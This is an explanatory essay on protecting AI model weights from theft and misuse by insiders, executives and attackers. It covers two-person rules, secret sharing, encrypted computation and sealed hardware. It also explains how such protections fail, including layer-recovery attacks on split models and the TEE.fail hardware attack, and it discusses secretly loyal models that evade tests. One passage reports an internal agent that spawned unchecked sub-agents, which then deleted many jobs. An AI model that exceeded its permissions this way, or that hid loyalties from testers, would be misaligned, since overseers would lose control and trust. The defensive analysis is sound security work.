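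A further reply in the providers' defense was that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. The critic pointed to the long history of successful attacks by people with physical access to hardware.

The audit is good evidence that an ordinary technician could not read the weights, but weaker evidence that a skilled team with an executive's support could not. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but its staff said they could not discuss particular partnerships, so outsiders cannot confirm that partners have them. In February 2026 Anthropic still claimed protection against corporate espionage and still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems.

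### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a standard independent of any one company's definitions. It defines five security levels by the attackers each level should usually stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
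| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these organisations |

RAND's level 3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes those with the most access, so the two standards differ despite the shared number. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3. That seems generous for a company that does not claim to be secure against its own privileged staff.

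RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 on its security scale. The scale remains in use, and Anthropic's current policy recommends security roughly equal to level 4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate top-level research. Anthropic has dropped the fixed lists of required controls that defined its own levels because it found the lists too rigid, and it now uses the ASL names mainly as descriptions.

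Other developers also have policies on weight security. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that 11 of the policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI wants its safeguards to withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's framework describes possible measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. These are aims, and an employee can still act alone unless a particular system requires a second approval.

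### Changing how a model behaves

Someone who wants to control a model may gain more by changing how it behaves for everyone than by stealing a copy. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts malicious changes to a model's weights as critical safety incidents, alongside theft.

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through training data and partly through a written specification of how the model should act. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and uses it in training. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before a user's message. A change to the prompt requires no training and can take effect within minutes.

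At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said publicly that week that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

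The company promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could examine them.

So xAI already required a review, but its systems put the change live without one. Users noticed quickly because the replies were strange. They might have taken much longer to notice an instruction that slightly favoured one politician or company. Publishing the prompt helps people notice subtle changes too, provided the published version is the one in use.

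Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had replaced an approved model with another.

### Secret loyalties

The most serious change of this kind would be a secret loyalty, which Forethought identified as a possible route to a coup. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* counts a loyalty as secret if tests fail to detect it or company rules keep evaluators from getting the information they need. The definition excludes systems that develop bad goals by accident, openly serve one person, or obey whoever is using them.

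Banerjee proposes controls at several points where someone could introduce such a loyalty. They differ in what they could catch.

| What someone might change | Proposed control | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Designated owners approve changes; safety staff can read the prompt and its history | Wording whose effect the reviewers do not recognise |
| Training data | Staff document where the data came from | Harmful patterns in data from an approved source |
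| Stored weights | Integrity checks, saved versions and regular audits | A loyalty already present in the approved version |
| Main model used inside the company | Several independent teams sign off, with a permanent record and outside audits | A loyalty that none of the teams' tests reveal |

The approval for the company's main model probably matters most. A researcher might be able to train a model loyal to themselves in a private experiment, but it would have little influence until other people relied on it. If independent teams must sign off on the main model, the researcher has to deceive or recruit people who do not share a manager.

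These approvals are better at catching unauthorised changes than at detecting a model's hidden loyalty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to have bad goals. If the tests fail, five teams may approve a model with a hidden loyalty as readily as one team would. Banerjee thinks that companies could introduce the security controls without much new research, though with some loss of productivity. He considers auditing models and filtering data to be difficult research problems still.

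Anthropic examined a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training to see whether they matched its constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The result is mildly reassuring about widespread problems, but a sample might miss a small amount of planted data.

A change to Anthropic's constitution is easier to review because anyone can read it. Anthropic plans to publish each new version within 90 days of deploying, internally or externally, a model trained on it. Outsiders could then spot a suspicious clause, but staff might already have used the model for three months.

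### Models in use inside the company

Staff usually get a new model before the public does. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic internally used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Employees may also have versions without the usual safety filters. An employee could use such a model to plan an attack without accessing its weights, so the two-person rule for weights would not apply.

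An incident that month showed how access to a model differs from access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. No one took any weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

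A company could require a second approval before giving anyone an unfiltered model, and further approvals for large jobs. The permission should also limit what the employee's AI agents may do. In another incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent created others that ran without the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake, and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked it.

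The law requires less than two-person approval. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Neither law sets a minimum standard for how developers manage these risks. The European Union's code of practice calls for protection against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves, but it applies only to companies that sign it.

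### When an executive makes the request

A two-person rule should treat a chief executive's request for access to the weights like anyone else's. The executive's account should not be able to skip the second approval or edit the list of approvers. That would at least prevent the executive from copying the weights secretly and without help.

How the approver is chosen also matters. Suppose 40 employees can approve access, and two would approve anything an executive wanted. If the executive chooses the approver, the request always succeeds. If software picks one at random, the request succeeds 5 per cent of the time, provided a refusal is final. A refusal should also alert someone outside the executive's control, or the executive could try again the next day.

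Random selection does not help if the executive can threaten all 40. The most serious requests, such as sending weights outside the company, therefore still need an approver the executive cannot dismiss, perhaps a board member or an outside assessor. Routine repairs do not need this, because waiting for a board member to approve each one would slow the company for little benefit.

Deployment decisions have a similar weakness. Pistillo and colleagues report that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the important ones, and the chief executive may have appointed both the chief scientist and the committee members.

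### Can an AI system be the second person?

Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. AI systems already do much of the reviewing too. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. The researchers calculate that people review at most about 0.0001 per cent of all agent activity.

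An AI reviewer can be good at spotting problems. In a pilot test that Anthropic described in February 2026, a Claude-based supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle. An AI reviewer can also read every request without the lapses in attention of a bored or tired colleague.

An accurate AI reviewer is not necessarily independent. A copy of Claude that reviews Claude's own code may share the original's flaws. Using another developer's model would reduce that problem, but an executive who could replace the reviewer or change its instructions might still influence its decision.

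A company can still benefit from an AI reviewer by letting it block requests without counting its approval toward the required number. The engineer who wanted to read the weights would need a human colleague's approval, and the AI could hold her request if her reason did not match the files she had asked for. A second person would have to be able to overrule the AI, since a mistaken refusal could leave the cluster broken all night.

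## Splitting a model so that no one holds a full copy

Approval rules inside an AI company protect a complete copy of the weights, stored on machines that administrators control. A chief executive whom the administrators obey, or an attacker who takes over their accounts, could take that copy. Another approach is to divide the model, or the key that decrypts it, among several parties so that none of them can use the model alone.

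### How secret sharing works

Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of shares recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who makes the shares, picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts.

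| Keyholder | Point on the line | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which no keyholder receives. Keyholders 1 and 2 can work it out together. Keyholder 1's share is 10 and keyholder 2's is 2, so the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from keyholder 1's share gives the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

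Working alone, keyholder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The slope would be 10 if the secret were 0, and 9 if it were 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, keyholder 1 has no reason to prefer one secret over another, and a faster computer would not help.

To require three shares, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line. In general, a k-of-n scheme uses a curve of degree k − 1 and gives each of the n keyholders one point on it. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime, since anyone could guess a secret that has only 11 possible values.

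A keyholder can submit a false share. If keyholder 2 submits 3 instead of 2, the first two shares give a slope of 4 and a secret of 6. Adding keyholder 3's share would reveal that a share is false, because the three points no longer lie on one line, but not which one. The dealer is also a risk, because they know the secret and could keep it. Keyholders can avoid this by generating the secret jointly, so that nobody ever sees it whole.

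### Locking a stored model

A company would normally split an encryption key rather than the weights. In Shamir's method each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model among three keyholders would produce three terabytes of shares, while a key is only about 32 bytes. The company encrypts the weights, splits the key, and deletes its own copies of the key and the unencrypted weights. After that, a copy of the encrypted file is of little use to anyone without enough shares to rebuild the key.

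This would suit a model that a company has trained but decided not to release. With a 3-of-5 key, neither an engineer nor the chief executive could open the file alone. The keyholders could also retire the model permanently by destroying any three shares. The cryptography is old and inexpensive, but companies may rarely use it for this purpose. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes a secure file format for distributing weights, notes that many commercial deployments control distribution through private clouds or legal agreements.

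The protection ends when the keyholders approve a run. Someone has to collect three shares, rebuild the key and load the decrypted weights onto chips. Whoever controls those machines may copy the weights, or save the key and use it later on another copy of the file. Unless special hardware guards the key, they can therefore keep a model they were only allowed to run briefly. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect copies that someone has already unlocked.

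So the keyholders need a way to run the model without assembling it. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) set a standard they called shared model governance, under which each party would have to consent to every use of the model and every step of its training. Reuel and colleagues found little work on the problem and called for proofs of concept.

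### Model splitting

In model splitting, each party holds some of the model's weights. Martic and colleagues describe two parties, Alice and Bob, who train a network together, with Alice holding the first layer and Bob the rest. Alice passes the training data through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers, called activations. Bob passes these through his layers, measures the error and works backwards to find how his weights should change. He then sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers.

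Running the trained model requires only the forward half of this exchange. Either party can stop the model from running by refusing to take part, and neither holds a full copy that could be stolen. The method also adds very little computation, since Alice and Bob do between them the work one machine would have done.

Its weakness is that Bob could train a replacement for Alice's layer. To see how much training this would take, the researchers trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, and several game-playing agents. They then reset part of each network, usually a single layer, and retrained it with full access to the original training data or games.

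Both image networks needed about 40 per cent of the original training to recover all of their original performance, but often far less to recover most of it. The number of weights in the missing part made almost no difference, so Alice would gain little from holding a bigger layer. The game-playing agents were harder to repair, perhaps because a damaged agent plays too badly to gather useful experience. One agent recovered much more easily when given a store of experience from before the damage.

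These results are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers tried only four ways of retraining and warned that much faster ones probably exist, so 40 per cent is an upper limit on the difficulty. They also found that ResNet50, which has connections that skip over layers, needed less retraining to regain partial performance than AlexNet, which has none. This is a bad sign for current language models, which have skip connections throughout.

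Bob may not need to retrain anything. The first layer of a language model is usually a table that gives a list of numbers for each token. If Bob knows the prompt, he can read the entries for its tokens from Alice's activations, and he can fill in the whole table by submitting every token once. Alice would do better to hold layers from the middle of the model, but Bob could still collect examples of what goes into them and what comes out. Martic and colleagues recognised that an attacker with earlier activations might do better than their tests suggested.

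### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation hides the weights much more thoroughly. Each party holds only shares of the weights and calculates with those shares, so no party sees a complete weight. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) explains the usual method, in which two random-looking shares add up to the actual value.

Suppose Alice and Bob hold a weight of 7 as the shares 9 and 9, again modulo 11, and an input of 5 as the shares 2 and 3. To add the two numbers, Alice adds her shares and gets 0, and Bob adds his and gets 1. Their results sum to 1, which is correct because 7 + 5 = 12, or 1 modulo 11. Neither has learned the weight or the input.

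Multiplication takes more work. Alice and Bob need two random numbers, say a = 2 and b = 9, and their product c, which is 18, or 7 modulo 11. They hold all three only as shares, so neither knows what they are. They use these numbers as masks and reveal only the differences 7 − a = 5 and 5 − b = 7. Because a and b are random, the differences say nothing about the weight or the input. The product they want is then

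c + 5b + 7a + 5 × 7 = 7 + 45 + 14 + 35 = 101,

which leaves a remainder of 2, the same as 7 × 5 = 35. Alice and Bob can each calculate their share of this sum alone. But they had to exchange messages to reveal the differences, and they can never use the same masks again. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. It also uses functions that are awkward to compute on shares, and Zhang and colleagues report that these take up more than 77 per cent of the running time.

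PUMA, the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights in this way, needed about five minutes per token with three parties, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for another system on ordinary processors, but an overhead of less than 7 per cent for protected hardware.

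More recent systems are much faster. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), two parties with one graphics chip each took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Each run also used up 160 gigabytes of masks and other single-use data, which took another 6.6 seconds to generate.

The slowdown depends heavily on the network between the parties. FuseFSS processed 128 tokens with BERT-base, a much smaller language model, in 1.15 seconds, and its projected time over a long-distance connection is about 10 seconds. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that one Nvidia A100 chip runs the unprotected model in 4.5 milliseconds. FuseFSS is therefore roughly 250 times slower without long-distance delays and 2,200 times slower with them, although the two tests used different chips. EncFormer's own system, which combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption,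 is about 30,000 times slower than the unprotected model.

Frontier models would be even harder to run this way. In the FuseFSS tests on two Llama models, the single-use material was about 7 bytes per weight, plus an amount for each token. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would use about 7 terabytes in every run. Adding keyholders also slows the computation. In the smallest test in *Federated Inference* (2026), the running time rose from 72 milliseconds with two parties to 158 with four, without any network delay.

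Most of this research aims to protect users' prompts. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they say otherwise, and a version that also split the weights between the two parties might well be slower. They assume that the parties follow the protocol and do not collude, and that a separate dealer prepares the masks. A dealer who colluded with either party could help it recover the hidden numbers.

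If the weights are split into shares held by different parties, no party can copy or run the model alone. But any group large enough to run the model can also copy it, because its members can combine their shares to reconstruct the weights. The parties therefore cannot require three approvals to run the model and four to copy it, even though copying is irreversible and deserves the higher threshold.

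The keyholders may also not know what they are approving, since they see only shares of the prompt and the answer. They could process a request for help designing a weapon without being able to read it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private computation can make abuse harder to monitor. They suggest controlling who has access, limiting how often people can use the model and checking answers when an authorised service reveals them. The keyholders would then also have to trust whoever runs that service.

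### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and whoever has the key can read it. One company could then run the whole model on its own machines, without the keyholders having to exchange messages at every step.

*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) explains that computing on encrypted data can protect either the weights or the user's input. Shared control requires encrypting the weights and splitting the key among the keyholders. The company running the model could copy the encrypted weights but not use them elsewhere, because it would need the keyholders to decrypt every answer. Each keyholder can apply their own share of the key to the encrypted answer, so they don't have to rebuild the key.

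The parties who decrypt the model's answers would have to check what they were decrypting. A dishonest company could send them a piece of the encrypted weights and claim it was an answer. Limiting the amount of data they decrypt each day would help, because an answer is tiny compared with a model.

The fastest published systems encrypt only the input. For example, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep users' prompts private from model providers. This encryption doesn't stop a provider that can read the weights from copying them.

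Even these systems are very slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that, before Llama-3-8B had written any of its answer, processing a 128-token prompt took 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same work takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, which an H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do in about 5 milliseconds. The encrypted version on one chip is nearly 20,000 times slower, which fits the general estimate in *LLM-Redactor* (2026) of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

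Encrypted calculation is quickly getting faster. An earlier system needed about ten minutes to run BERT-base on an A100 chip, and You and colleagues cut this to 24.6 seconds. Memory has also been an obstacle. *Cerium* (2025) found that the weights of Llama-3-8B grew to 112 terabytes in the form that encrypted calculation requires, though its compression method reduced such data more than a hundredfold. Encrypting the weights as well would add work, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an extra step.

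Neither kind of cryptography is close to working for frontier training. Even a 250-fold slowdown would turn a three-week training run into one lasting more than 14 years. A slow method might still be acceptable for running a finished model if people needed only a few answers, as when a safety team tests a dangerous model that its developer has withheld.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

A newer design keeps most of the speed of model splitting while making stolen pieces harder to combine. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research presented it in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The company wants strangers to train large models together by pooling their computers.

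The purpose of splitting the model is commercial. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) explains that contributors would share the income from the finished model. Anyone who obtained a full set of weights could run the model elsewhere without paying the others.

Ordinary model splitting would only briefly delay a thief who wanted a full copy. It divides the model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and several computers hold copies of each stage. A thief could join the system, copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under a new name to copy another, until they had every stage.

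The design therefore keeps changing the stages so that pieces taken at different times do not work together. For example, a model might have two stages, where the first multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The participants double the first number and halve the second, which gives 12 and 2.5. Later they triple the first and divide the second by three, which gives 36 and about 0.83. The whole model still multiplies by 30 after each change. But a thief who took the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change would have 12 and about 0.83, which together multiply by only 10.

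In a real model, the activations passing between two stages are lists of numbers, with 2,048 numbers per token in the larger language model tested. The first stage generates a random matrix T that rotates or reflects these lists. It builds T into its own final weights and sends T to the next stage, which builds the inverse, T⁻¹, into its first weights. T and T⁻¹ cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same. Both stages then delete T.

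To make mismatched stages fit together, a thief would need the combined effect of all the changes in between. But participants see each change as it happens, so someone who held neighbouring stages at consecutive times could line them up. To prevent this, newcomers must wait for two changes before joining.

Long and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, language models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. At lower numerical precision, rounding errors eventually ruined the models unless the system kept a high-precision copy of each stage and applied the changes to that copy. With a change every 30 seconds, the larger model took about 3 per cent longer to respond and used about 10 per cent more memory.

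The researchers also trained GPT-2, an older language model, in three sizes, with and without the changes. The results were nearly identical, and training took 1.6 per cent longer with the changes. They had to use a training algorithm called Muon because the popular alternative, Adam, stores information that the system cannot convert when the weights change.

They then tried to repair a stolen model, assuming the attacker had every layer of the 1-billion-weight model but had taken each one at a different time. At first the combined model was about as bad at predicting text as one with random weights. Training it to a modest standard took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to reach that standard from scratch.

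### What the tests leave open

This result is promising for small models, but a frontier model may be a thousand times larger. The researchers simulated all the participants on a single machine, so they did not measure real network delays or test attacks that exploit the timing of messages. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover only about three and a half days of service. Their analysis suggests errors would stay small for longer, but a public service would have to run for months.

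The 60 per cent figure may not hold for a large model either. In the test, every layer was its own stage, so the attacker had a mismatch to repair at every layer. A real system would probably put many layers in each stage to reduce communication. An attacker would then have large blocks that still worked and fewer mismatches to repair, which might take much less training.

A thief could also repair the joins without training if they saw the activations that the same prompt produced at two different times. They could then work out the combined changes with ordinary algebra. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the thief would need identical inputs at both times, and they say operators could easily prevent that. Their view seems plausible but needs testing against people trying to get round the defences.

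The design offers little protection against participants who collude. Stages from the same moment fit together, so a group that holds every stage at once has the whole model. Long and colleagues assume that any such group controls only a small part of the computing power. Suppose a model has ten stages, with three copies of each, and the system reassigns computers at random after every change. By their formula, a group with 1 per cent of the computers would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of obtaining the model in a year. A group with 10 per cent would probably succeed within hours.

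The researchers recommend keeping each computer on one stage, which would make this much harder. Even so, the design suits a crowd of strangers better than a few companies. If five companies shared a model equally, each would have 20 per cent of the computers.

This design also gives no single participant a veto over running the model, because another copy of the same stage can take over. The researchers warn that nobody can inspect or disable the full set of weights, which could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and enforce rules on its use. A dangerous model split this way could be worse than one owned by a single company, which can at least switch the model off.

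### When a shareholder disappears

A keyholder may go bankrupt, lose its share or refuse to answer, and the effect depends on the method.

| Method | Does it stop one holder copying or running the model? | If a holder disappears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key to a stored model | Both, until the first approved run | The others can unlock it if enough shares remain | Ready to use |
| Model splitting | Both, unless the holder rebuilds the missing part | The model stops unless someone has a backup | Small research models |
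| Multi-party computation on shared weights | Both | With two parties, the model is lost; some versions with more parties can continue | Up to 8 billion weights, mostly to protect prompts |
| Homomorphic encryption with encrypted weights and a shared key | Both, since a copy is useless without the key | Answers stay locked if too few keyholders remain | The fastest systems encrypt only prompts |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | Copying only | Another copy of the stage takes over | Simulations with about 1 billion weights |

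Backups make a split model more reliable but easier to steal. Suppose five companies each hold one-fifth of a model's layers. All five would have to collude to copy the model, but any one of them could stop it from running by leaving. If each company also keeps a backup of its neighbour's part, the model can still run after any one company leaves. But some groups of three companies now hold all five parts, and losing two neighbours still stops the model. A 3-of-5 key is better because opening the file also takes three companies, but any three will do, so any two can leave.

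Keyholders can replace a missing member by issuing new shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, they could add the line 4x to the old one. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, and the secret is still 7. If keyholder 1 has left with the old share of 10 and later steals keyholder 2's new share, which is also 10, combining the two gives 10 instead of 7. But this protects the secret only if the others delete their old shares, since any two old shares still give 7.

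A company that trains a model in the usual way and then splits it could also keep a full copy. It can show that it handed out the shares, but it cannot easily prove that it deleted the original. The parties could avoid this by splitting the model before training begins, so that no full copy ever exists. Of the methods that allow this, only model splitting and Unextractable Protocol Models are fast enough for a large training run.

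## Sealed hardware that releases a model only on agreed conditions

Cryptography can keep a model's weights secret while it runs, but it makes a large model hundreds or thousands of times slower. Sealed hardware usually reduces its speed by less than a tenth. The chip works on the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Anthropic explains that the multiplications in a neural network need direct access to the numbers, so the chip has to decrypt them somewhere. Everyone who relies on this method therefore has to trust the hardware.

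In a data centre, the protected area is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a physical server, and the server's administrator can normally read everything in its memory. If the virtual machine is confidential, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the administrator sees only scrambled data. Recent graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the calculation for AI, have a similar mode.

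A remote party also needs to know that the protection is on and which software is running. It can check both through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each current NVIDIA GPU contains a private signing key, which the company adds at the factory and never exposes to software. When the machine starts, it calculates a short code, called a measurement, from the software it has loaded. Changing even one character of the software changes the measurement.

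### Releasing the key

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a hospital group's own servers. In the process that NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes, the developer encrypts the weights, builds the software that will run them, and writes a release policy listing the measurements, chips and security settings it will accept. The encrypted weights can travel by any route, since a thief could not use them without the key. A service called a key broker holds the key and applies the policy.

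The hospital's staff start the developer's software on their machine. A verifier sends the machine a single-use random number. The processor and the GPU reply with signed evidence that includes this number, so nobody can pass the check with an old reply. The verifier rejects the machine if its software has an unexpected measurement, its firmware is out of date or a security feature is off.

If the evidence matches the policy, the broker sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The machine decrypts the weights there and starts answering questions. The hospital's administrators can still switch off or disconnect the machine, but they cannot read the weights with their normal tools.

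NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several remaining dangers, including flaws in the software that runs the model, physical attacks and a compromised key-release administrator. The compromised administrator matters most for shared control, because an administrator who can access the key can give it to anyone.

### Where several parties can enter

Companies mostly use this technology to give one party control. NVIDIA markets a version that lets an AI laboratory run dedicated machines on someone else's premises while keeping the infrastructure provider out. That would help with the dispute over whether cloud companies could steal Claude's weights, but it doesn't restrain the laboratory. A chief executive who controls the release policy could still put the model in a hundred data centres without asking anyone.

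One way to change this is to have several parties sign the policy. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, the broker would ignore any policy that carried fewer than three valid signatures. The keyholders could also set different thresholds for different acts, such as three signatures for software that only answers questions and four for software that can export the weights. Multi-party computation on shared weights cannot make this distinction.

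The keyholders would be signing a measurement, and they can't tell from it what the software does. They need the source code and the ability to build the software from it themselves and get the same measurement. Every security patch changes the measurement, so it needs new signatures. A keyholder who delays could leave a known flaw open for weeks. Letting fewer people approve urgent patches would help, but a patch is a good place to hide code that leaks the weights.

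Joint signatures achieve little if one company runs the broker and its administrator can ignore them. The parties could instead use secret sharing to divide the key among five brokers run by separate organisations. Each broker would check the machine's evidence independently and send its share straight into the protected area, where any three shares rebuild the key. A dishonest administrator could then leak only one share, which is not enough to rebuild the key.

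Three dishonest brokers could still rebuild the key elsewhere and copy the model, whatever the export policy required. Running the brokers in sealed hardware too would prevent this by stopping their own operators from reading the shares. The system would then be safer against dishonest staff but even more dependent on the chips.

Sharing the broker doesn't have to make the model unreliable. If each of five brokers is offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a machine that needs all five fails to get its key about 5 per cent of the time. A machine that needs any three of the five fails about 0.001 per cent of the time.

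Parts of this approach already protect other secrets. Turnkey, which sells key-management systems, offers a way to release keys only if enough approvers agree and the exact software specified is running. Polygon, a blockchain company, says that independent organisations operate the policies for its users' keys, and that no party can use those keys alone. A shared broker for a frontier model would be a new use of fairly familiar tools.

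A regulator could also take part. The certificate company DigiCert describes an arrangement in which the regulator relies on the verifier's findings and the key broker enforces them. A regulator that only receives the findings can complain about a release, but to stop one it needs to hold a share of the key or a required signature.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside sealed hardware, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for attested key release. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customers control. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE released a preview specification, a software kit and 91 public tests.

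The exchange works much like the one at the hospital. The machine's evidence also includes a temporary encryption key. The broker uses it to encrypt the model's key so that only that running copy of the software can decrypt it. Without the temporary key, an attacker might pass along genuine evidence from an approved machine and have the model's key sent to a different one.

OPAQUE says it carried out this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public tests use no such hardware. They check whether the code correctly accepts or rejects made-up certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary program, with a placeholder for the key.

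Code that passes all 91 tests should refuse a machine with the wrong measurement. Developers need a separate test on the server itself to learn whether it protects its memory and accurately reports its software.

The developer signs the conditions, so the standard restricts the customer but lets the developer approve whatever it likes. This would probably be easy to change. Cryptographers can split a signing key so that several people must cooperate to produce what looks like one ordinary signature. A group could then sign the conditions without any change to the broker's software.

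### Permission built into the model

Some researchers want to build the need for permission into the model itself, so that the control would work on any computer. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, proposes models that people could download freely but use properly only with the owner's consent. A user would send the owner a code derived from a question, and the owner would return a signed token valid for that question alone. Without the right token, the model would give poor answers.

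If a check merely runs before the model, a user who has the whole program can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle it with the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would cost as much as training a new model.

They prove that this is possible in principle if a powerful form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, works for the model. Known versions are far too slow for a large neural network. They also prove that no design is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the attacker can train a copy on those answers. In their formula, the number of answers that is enough to train a copy rises with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, so halving that error takes about four times as many answers. To guard against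 copying, the owner would have to limit how many answers each user gets.

Their working version, OML 1.0, does much less. It trains secret responses, called fingerprints, into a model so that its owner can recognise it later, and it imposes financial penalties on people who use the model without permission. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security". It may deter a business with money at stake, but it would not stop someone who wanted to use the model once to design a weapon.

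Even the ideal version gives one owner control, although several parties could share the key that signs the tokens. As with multi-party computation, those parties might not know what they were approving, because the code derived from a question can hide the question's content.

*Consensus Learning with Multi-Party Perturbation Triggers for Secure Model Access* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work properly only when its input contains a trigger that combines contributions from several parties. The trigger is a small change to the input data that carries features identifying those parties. In tests on four image datasets, accuracy with the trigger stayed within 2 per cent of an unprotected model's, but fell below 10 per cent without it.

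Two of those datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, have ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10 per cent. That is a strong result for inputs without the trigger. But someone who holds the weights can retrain them, as Martic and colleagues did with damaged image networks, and a model that has only learned to withhold its performance may be easier to repair than one with a missing layer. The method is also far from being shown to work on language models, since all four datasets consist of small images.

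Sealed hardware has an advantage over both designs because the user never gets readable weights to alter or retrain. It loses that advantage if someone breaks into the hardware.

### Physical attacks and trust in the chip maker

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could look for repeats to work out what some of the data meant and eventually recover secret keys.

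SecurityWeek reports that these included the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with one of these keys can run AI software without protection while the verifier receives evidence that the protection is in place. The attack also bypassed the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs, even though the GPUs have their own signing keys. The broker would send the model's key to the attacker, and its records would show nothing wrong.

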